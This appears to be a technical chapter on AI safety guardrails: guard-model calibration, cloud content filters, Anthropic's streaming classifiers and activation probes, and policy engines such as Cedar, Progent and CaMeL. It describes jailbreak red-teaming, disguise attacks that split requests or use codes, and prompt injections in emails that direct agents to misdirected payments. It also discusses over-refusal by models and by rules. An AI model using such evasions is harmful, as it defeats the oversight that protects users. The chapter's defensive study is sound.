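The usual measure of whether a harm score is calibrated, so that it matches the actual share of harmful requests, is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability the model gave to the label it chose, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

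Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a guard model's confidence averages 95% in a bin where only 80% of its verdicts are right, the gap for that bin is 15 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that all were poorly calibrated. They consider a calibration error above 10% poor, and the lowest averages were 14.4% on requests, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on answers, for MD-Judge. Most of the models were overconfident, and several made more than half of their predictions with confidence above 90%. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

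Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem remains. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard classifies well, but that its confidence estimates are less reliable than those of the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard, which had an average calibration error of 8.75%. Qwen3Guard also made more errors with a confidence above 90%. Training a second model to judge the first has not solved the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard model's verdict is right, and the best had a calibration error of 20.6% on unfamiliar datasets. Mistral calls its model's score calibrated in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), but the results on the model card are F1 scores, which don't measure calibration.

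Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence that divides the two logits by a number $T$ before computing the score. If the logits differ by 6, the score is 0.998. With $T = 6$, the difference shrinks to 1 and the score falls to 0.73. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted $T$ for four general models used as moderators and got values between 5.7 and 8.1, which indicates extreme overconfidence. Scaling cut their calibration errors from 12.5–19.8% to 3.5–5.1%.

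That result came from fitting $T$ on half of the data and testing it on the other half. When Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on one dataset and applied it to others, the benefit nearly disappeared. WildGuard's average error on requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. Like a threshold, $T$ depends on the data used to fit it. Liu and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no labelled data and adjusts for the label the model favours when the input is blank. It helped most of the guard models on requests but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1%.

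The benefit of temperature scaling depends on how the operator uses the score. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so an operator who sets the threshold at the 50th highest harmless score will block exactly the same requests before and after scaling.

Calibration matters when the operator treats the score as a probability. Suppose that missing a harmful request costs $M$ and blocking a harmless one costs $F$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when $sM \geq (1-s)F$, which gives a threshold of

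$$\tau = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1, but only if the scores are calibrated for the operator's own traffic. Scores calibrated on a benchmark usually aren't. If half the requests in a test set are harmful, an accurate score of 0.8 means the odds that a request is harmful are 4 to 1. In traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, the same evidence gives odds of about 4 to 999, so only 0.4% of the requests with that score would be harmful. Setting the threshold from a sample of harmless traffic avoids this problem, because it doesn't require the score to be a probability.

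### Filters with customer-set levels

Companies that rent a model through a cloud service can often use the provider's filter and set its threshold, usually by choosing one of a few named levels. The table gives the settings that three large providers documented in 2025. Providers revise these settings, particularly the defaults, so customers should check the current documentation.

| Service | What the filter grades | What the customer can block | Default |
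|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety, as built into Azure's OpenAI service | Severity | Low and above, medium and above, or high only | Medium and above |
| Gemini API safety settings | Probability of harm | Low and above, medium and above, high only, or nothing | Off for Gemini 2.5 models |
| Amazon Bedrock content filters | Confidence that the content is harmful | Low and above, medium and above, high only, or nothing | No filter until the customer sets one up |

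Filters that grade severity and filters that grade probability can give opposite results. A probability filter may block a mildly violent sentence because it is almost certainly violent, while a severity filter lets it through. A probability filter may also pass a request that is unlikely to be harmful but would be catastrophic if it were.

The names of the levels can also be misleading, because "high" means nearly opposite things in Bedrock and the Gemini API. Bedrock's "high" filter strength is its strictest setting and blocks content even when confidence that it is harmful is low. In the Gemini API, blocking "only high" is the most permissive setting that still blocks anything.

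With so few levels, a customer can't aim for an exact false positive rate. One level might block 0.2% of the customer's harmless traffic and the next 3%. The customer can still run a sample of its harmless requests through each level and choose the strictest one with a false positive rate it can accept. Azure's standalone service allows somewhat finer control, because it returns a severity number that the customer's own code compares with a threshold.

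## Classifiers that watch the conversation as the answer is written

A general guard model covers many kinds of harm, and operators can usually accept that it misses some cases. Misses are harder to accept when someone wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because one success could kill many people and capable people may spend weeks looking for a way past the check. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers specifically for these weapons. They score the request and then the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

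In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) mainly target the universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a system's safeguards across most harmful questions in a field. They worry less about an occasional harmful answer because a person without training would need accurate, detailed help with nearly all of the many steps in making a weapon.

### From written rules to training data

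The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Anthropic turns the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training, writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
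2. The researchers translate the examples, reword them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, which changes the text but not the label.
3. A model generates further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests and answers to keep false alarms down.

When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand. It then has to retrain its classifiers, a step gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't require, but they run faster than gpt-oss-safeguard because they don't reason before classifying text.

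### Scoring an unfinished answer

The first system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier scores the request. The output classifier reads only the answer and gives a new score after every token. That score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far:

$$p_t = P(\text{complete answer is harmful} \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_t)$$

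The system stops the answer at the first token where $p_t$ reaches the threshold. It can't reverse that decision, so whether an answer is stopped depends on its highest score, and longer answers have more chances to cross the threshold by mistake. Training therefore shifts gradually from using each token's own score to using the highest score so far.

Sharma and colleagues checked how often such a block comes too late, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them. The researchers took the answers that the output classifier had caught and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. A grading model found harmful content in 117 of these fragments, or 1.17% of all attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that the system never blocked.

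### How the first system performed

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to break it, a practice called red teaming. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. When graders required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across several reports.

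This result applies only to the prototype, which refused too much claude.ai traffic (about 44%) to be usable as a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a bug bounty programme that found one universal jailbreak.

The researchers traced the success of one report to a software fault, though it had seemed to contain such a method. The classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the surrounding code could still send the user up to 128 more tokens.

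The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer very useful.

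Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and rules limited to chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations. The same methods produced a false positive rate of about 1.74% when the rules covered the wider range of weapons.

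The practical version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Almost all of this came from reading the input, which averaged about 19,300 tokens per exchange, compared with about 600 for the answer. The practical version's robustness is less certain than the prototype's, because the evidence comes from automated attacks rather than from people adapting their attacks to it.

### Why one side of a conversation is not enough

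The answer "Yes, the second one, but use twice as much" could be about cough syrup or a poison, and an output classifier that reads only the answer can't tell which. An input classifier that reads only the request can miss harm that appears when the model combines harmless-looking parts of the request in its answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited both gaps. Some scattered a request through harmless material, and others got the model to answer in substitute terms that made sense only alongside the request. The first system's input classifier was vulnerable even though its training included attempts to set up such codes.

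These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, two of the attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between these two results suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it. It scores the request alone, then rescores the conversation as each new batch of tokens arrives. The system stores its intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess the request each time.

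The classifier needed no special training. Anthropic gave its existing input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, the answer as well as the prompt. This model was larger than the old output classifier, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

The first score is $s(x)$ and the later ones are $s(x, Y)$, so retrying can help an attacker only if the request itself passes.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic used eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but the difference could be due to chance. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would be expected to produce about four vulnerabilities,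 and would produce two or fewer about 21% of the time.

The time attackers needed also favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and its discoverer reported spending 100 hours on it.

### A cheap check before a costly one

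Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes money. In a cascade, a cheap first stage scores everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costlier second stage. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first escalates a share $f$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

Anthropic's first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as its second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs an average of $0.333 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.433$ units. The first stage accounts for $0.333 / 0.433$, or about 77%, of that.

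By this calculation, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the second stage's compute by a factor of three, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the estimated 2.3.

A cascade also makes false alarms in the first stage less harmful, because they use computing time instead of causing refusals. If 10% of harmless exchanges reach the second stage and it wrongly blocks 0.5% of those, only 0.05% of harmless exchanges end in a refusal. But the second stage can't catch anything the first one misses. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the cascade blocks 94% overall. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to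 flag the vast majority of its recorded attacks.

Red teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against this cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Nobody in the bounty programme found a single method that made the model answer all the questions as fully as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

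### Detecting harm from the activations

With the first stage taking 77% of the budget, the obvious way to save more was to make it cheaper. Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe. It is a logistic classifier like the probe in refusal-gated decoding, but it learns to detect harmful exchanges and gives a new score at every token. Let $\psi_t$ be the activations at token $t$, taken from all of the model's layers and joined into one long list. The logit $z_t$ and harm score $p_t$ are

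$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

A classifier that reuses the model's own activations can score every token with little computation, so it suits text that is still being written. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a classifier needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter open model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

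In an earlier Anthropic project, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. The 2026 system made two changes to how the probe learns.

**Smoothing.** The first change averages the logits over the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$ in the tests:

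$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Without smoothing, one alarming word in a history lesson could stop the answer. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. That token would score 99.97% on its own, but the average logit of −3.25 gives a score of 3.7%. Smoothing also delays detection slightly. If the text turns harmful and the logits jump from −4 to 4 and stay there, the smoothed score takes eight tokens to reach 50%.

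In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average, in which older tokens gradually count for less. The system then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

**A weighted loss.** The second change deals with a mismatch between the labels and the task. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the scores in that paragraph towards 50%, because one copy has the label "harmful" and the other "harmless". The weighted loss counts mainly the tokens that score highest:

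$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\eta}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\eta}}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of token $t$, and $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_t$ if the exchange is harmful and $-\log(1-p_t)$ if it is harmless. $p_t$ is now computed from the smoothed logit. The constant $\eta$, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss is weighted toward tokens with high scores.

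Take an exchange with only three tokens, whose smoothed logits are −3, −3 and 3. The third token gets 99.5% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, it was appropriate for the probe to give no high score until the third token, and the weighted loss barely penalises it. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty is large because the same high score would have stopped a legitimate answer.

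Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. When it used activations from all layers, the probe nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. It did worse without the smoothing, without the weighting, or with fewer layers. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block on its own.

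Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, even though they were trained on similar data. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

### The production system

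In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score crosses a threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

To take invented numbers, a probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −4 give a combined logit of −0.15, or a score of 46%. So the classifier can outweigh a fairly confident probe, and whether the system blocks depends on the final threshold.

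Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so it would have refused about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average compute of about $0.055 \times 1 = 0.055$, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction and puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

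Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table compares the four systems, with the compute used by the older two-classifier design set to 100.

| System | Compute | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
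|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is large and clear. The ranking by vulnerabilities is much less certain, because the production system had only one, and a second would have doubled its rate to 0.010, the highest of the three newer systems. Together, the three had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that judging both sides of the conversation helps, although the campaigns differed in their questions, rewards and main models.

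### Two refusal rates for the older design

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the older design, but their table lists the older design at 0.073%. The 0.38% and 0.073% figures come from different classifiers and different measurements.

The 0.38% is the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported for the chemical-weapons version in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.073% comes from a later version of the same two-classifier design, with rules for all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic set that version's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations, then measured the 0.073% on live traffic in the first week after deployment.

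Anthropic describes the new system as an 87% improvement, which is correct against a baseline of 0.38%, but the improvement is about 32% against a baseline of 0.073%. The second comparison is fairer because both systems cover the same range of weapons and faced production traffic, though with different models and in different weeks.

The production system refuses about 500 exchanges per million, more than the two-stage cascade (360) or the exchange classifier (380). Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in return for a system that uses much less compute and may also be harder to break.

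These production figures are all flag rates, so they may include correct refusals. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the research paper defines it as the share of all queries refused.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google has used similar probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which covers requests but not answers. Their cascade has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

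$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s(x) \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Anthropic's probe always requires a second check before blocking, but Google's can block alone when its score is very high. This avoids a second check on obvious attacks, but a harmless request that mistakenly scores that high is also blocked without review. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

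The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging across tokens can hide a short harmful passage. If 50 consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt have a logit of 5 and the rest have a logit of −2, the average is about −1.97, which looks harmless.

Kramár and colleagues solved this by averaging over short windows, ten tokens by default, and taking the highest average, which is 5 in the example. They found that training on long prompts gave similar results but required more than ten times the resources. None of their methods gave much protection against attackers who adapted to the probe.

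### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the current version of the two-tier cascade it uses for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that check whether a conversation touches on one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, the second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, determines which part, if any, of OpenAI's list of threats the answer falls under. The system blocks answers that fall under the high-risk parts.

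A student's question about how viruses enter cells would probably reach the second tier, because it is about biology, and then pass. Anthropic's first stage is instead meant to detect the harm itself. Detecting a topic is easier, and a disguised request may still be recognisably about biology, but every ordinary biology question then needs the second check, which takes more compute. A disguise that also hides the subject could get past the first tier. The second tier's reasoning can also vary from run to run, as in any guard model that samples its reasoning.

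OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a family of models in July. OpenAI added activation classifiers with two of them, the main model, Sol, and a cheaper one, Terra. Astra also has them, for higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while the reasoning model checks it. The answer then continues or stops. A false alarm makes the user wait briefly, and harmful text doesn't appear during the check.

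In a test by SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

### Finding where the harm begins

A long session with an agent can contain one harmful request among hours of ordinary work. A single verdict on the whole session would not tell the system when to step in. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that the company Reflection AI built to find such moments in sessions with its model Beam. They also compare its design with those of the larger companies:

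| Developer | How the probe combines tokens | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Running average | One turn |
| Google | Highest weighted average in any short window | The whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Weighted average that favours recent tokens | One turn |
| Reflection AI | A memory that updates with each token | One request, action or explanation |

Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on labels for passages and on labels for whole sessions, then measured how well each detected harm at low false positive rates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes trained on passage labels were clearly better at finding harmful requests, scoring about 0.90 against about 0.64. Those trained on session labels were slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm at all, at about 0.96 against 0.95.

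With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. Few services could interrupt one harmless session in 20, and with the limit lowered to 1%, the probe caught 65%. But the harmless validation sessions were unusually difficult, and the 5% threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 real coding sessions. On single requests outside a longer session, language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

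The timing was less reliable than the detection. In the 2,828 test sessions with harmful passages, the first alert came during the first harmful passage in 56%, after it in 28%, and before it in 10%. The remaining 6% had no alert. Some of the early alerts may have been correct, since a manual check suggested that the labels had missed some harmful passages.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still succeeded on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacks were not developed against the probe, so an attacker who could adapt to it would probably do better.

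Running the probe also slows the system more than the added computation alone would, because each token must be scored before the user receives it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing the model's processors, Beam produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the server then needed five processors instead of four.

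## Fixed rules and policy engines

A fixed rule tests a written condition, such as whether a message contains a certain word or a payment exceeds a limit. Unlike the classifiers described so far, it needs no training examples and doesn't produce a score. It takes almost no computing time, and anyone who reads it can predict its result. But it works only if the condition matches the harm, and such a match is rare in conversation and more common when an agent takes an action.

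### Word lists and patterns

The simplest rule blocks every message that contains a word on a list. A regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, is more flexible and can match "kill", "kills" and "killing" without matching "skill". Here is what that pattern would do with four messages:

| Message | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Block | No |
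| "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" | Block | Yes |
| "What could I feed next door's dog so that it never wakes up?" | Allow | No |
| "How do I improve my writing skills?" | Allow | Yes |

Fixes to the rules tend to cause new errors. If the developer makes an exception for "kill" near "process", the filter also lets through a question about how to kill a witness during the appeal process. Blocking "feed" near "dog" would catch the third message, but it would also block ordinary questions about what to feed a dog.

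The Python question comes from XSTest, the over-refusal test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses it to check that a guard model considers context and doesn't just react to keywords. Language models can make the same mistake as a word list. *XSTest* (2023) attributes many needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", or giving too much weight to particular words, and reports that GPT-4 refused to provide email addresses for public bodies such as the UK's National Health Service. Unlike a word list, though, a model can be trained to use context.

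Patterns work better on text with a fixed form, such as payment card numbers or an attack that always uses the same template. *CT0* (2026) reports a test of this with two fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts, and the agent completed the user's task in 42. With a regular expression as the guard, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 18 tasks. The wording of the attacks never changed, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern would catch a reworded one.

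### A rule for payments

A tool call has a fixed structure, with a tool name and arguments of known types. A rule can therefore compare the number in the "amount" field with a limit, and a call for 620 will exceed a limit of 500 however the request is worded. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through tool calls, so tool calls are a natural place for a deterministic check.

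Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, but only up to 500 dollars at a time and only if the recipient is on an approved list. It could write this rule in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. It specifies who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, and can add conditions. In simplified form:

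```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
when {
  context.amount <= 500 &&
  ["Hill Printing", "Ames Catering"].contains(context.recipient)
};
```

The agent proposes to pay Hill Printing 480 dollars. The policy engine, the program that applies the rules, allows the payment because the amount is below the limit and Hill Printing is on the list.

The agent then reads an email with a hidden instruction and proposes to pay 480 dollars to an unknown account. The amount is acceptable, but the recipient isn't on the list, so the rule doesn't permit the payment. According to AWS, a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule, and the engine denies any request that no rule permits. The payment tool therefore doesn't run, regardless of how persuasive the email was or what temperature the model used.

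The rule can't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Hill Printing's invoice might be a forgery, or the company might already have paid it. A criminal might have persuaded the accounts department to change the printer's bank details. In each case the engine receives the same two facts, an amount of 480 and an approved name, and permits the payment. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests limits on agents' authority, describes 14 cases of this "intent overlap", where the attacker's goal required the same type of action as the user's legitimate task.

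The rule also applies to each payment separately, so it would allow ten payments of 480 dollars in a row. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on earlier actions. One of AWS's example rules permits a transfer only if the agent has checked the balance of the receiving account within the past hour.

Such rules are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that may transfer at most 5,000 dollars in total and requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when the rule checks each request. A rule that adds up requests denies the third, which brings the total to 6,000 dollars. The two versions differ by one word. AWS's tools for analysing Cedar rules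 mathematically don't work on conditions about past events.

### Who writes the rules

AWS sells a service called AgentCore Policy that applies these rules to customers' agents. It left preview in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Tool calls pass through a gateway outside the agent's code, and the engine checks each call before the tool runs. The same rules, request and history always produce the same decision.

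A language model can still help write the rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that customers can describe a rule in English and have the service draft it in Cedar. Automated checks then look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, but they can't confirm that the draft expresses what the customer meant. If a customer asks for a rule allowing "small payments", the model has to choose a limit, and the engine will enforce that limit exactly, even if the customer had a different one in mind.

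A model can also supply the facts that a fixed rule checks. AgentCore Policy has worked with AWS's content filters since June 2026, according to the company's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A rule can, for instance, deny a call when the filter's score for a prompt attack is above a set threshold. The comparison is fixed, but the score comes from a classifier and can be wrong.

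In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate a policy into Cedar. The policy had 88 rules for agents that work with medical records, and Hong and colleagues had earlier coded 23 of the rules by hand. Cedar's tools checked the translated rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the original meaning. The researchers then replayed recorded agent sessions through the Cedar rules.

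In 259 sessions on ordinary tasks, the agent tried to write to the records system, and the rules blocked 253 of them. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of how much of the policy the rules cover. But they didn't measure whether agents could still do their work, and a hospital could hardly use a system that blocked 98% of sessions involving an update. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before writing. An agent designed to take those steps might do much better, but replaying old sessions can't show whether it would. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off.

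### Rules for each task

A single set of rules is hard to get right for an agent that does many jobs. Sending an email is part of the task "email Alice an update" but not of "summarise my unread emails". Progent therefore has a language model write a separate policy for each task and revise it as the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

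1. The model writes a first policy from the user's request, which permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes to permit three more tools. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to permit Slack messages only to that name. This narrows the permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
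4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the instruction had fooled the model into proposing such a rule, that would have been another expansion in need of approval.

Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ permits. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

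An SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, searches for a call that the new policy permits and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the change narrows the policy.

The check on each call and the comparison of policies are deterministic, but the policies' content depends on the language model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. The approver, whether a person or an automatic setting, also matters.

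On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Since the approval step wasn't stopping anything, the low rates show that the model usually wrote good policies. When a person reviewed the policies and expansions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so this review might not take much time.

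Shi and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from Progent's scope. One stays within the agent's permissions, for example by tricking the agent into choosing the attacker's product over a rival's. The other affects only the text the agent writes.

### Keeping untrusted data away from the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, limits what untrusted text can influence. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about the next day's meeting and tells the agent to look for Bob's address in the latest email.

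A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to get the last email, extract Bob's address, and send the reminder there. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address, but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source. Because the address came from an email, which anyone could have written, the interpreter treats it as untrusted.

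The privileged model never reads the email, so an instruction in it such as "forward all messages to Eve" can't add a fourth step to the program. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning Eve's address as Bob's. CaMeL can block this attack without recognising it, because a rule that permits sending only to trusted recipients stops the program or asks the user for approval.

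The interpreter, the labels and the rules are deterministic, but the privileged language model can still write a bad program and the quarantined one can extract the wrong fact. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Willison worries about user fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests start approving everything.

CaMeL checks its rules only when the program calls a tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. In one example, a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT can detect it at the start and prompt the model to repair the plan. CaMeLoT has to simplify loops to check the program in advance, so it may reject some safe plans.

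### The cost in completed tasks

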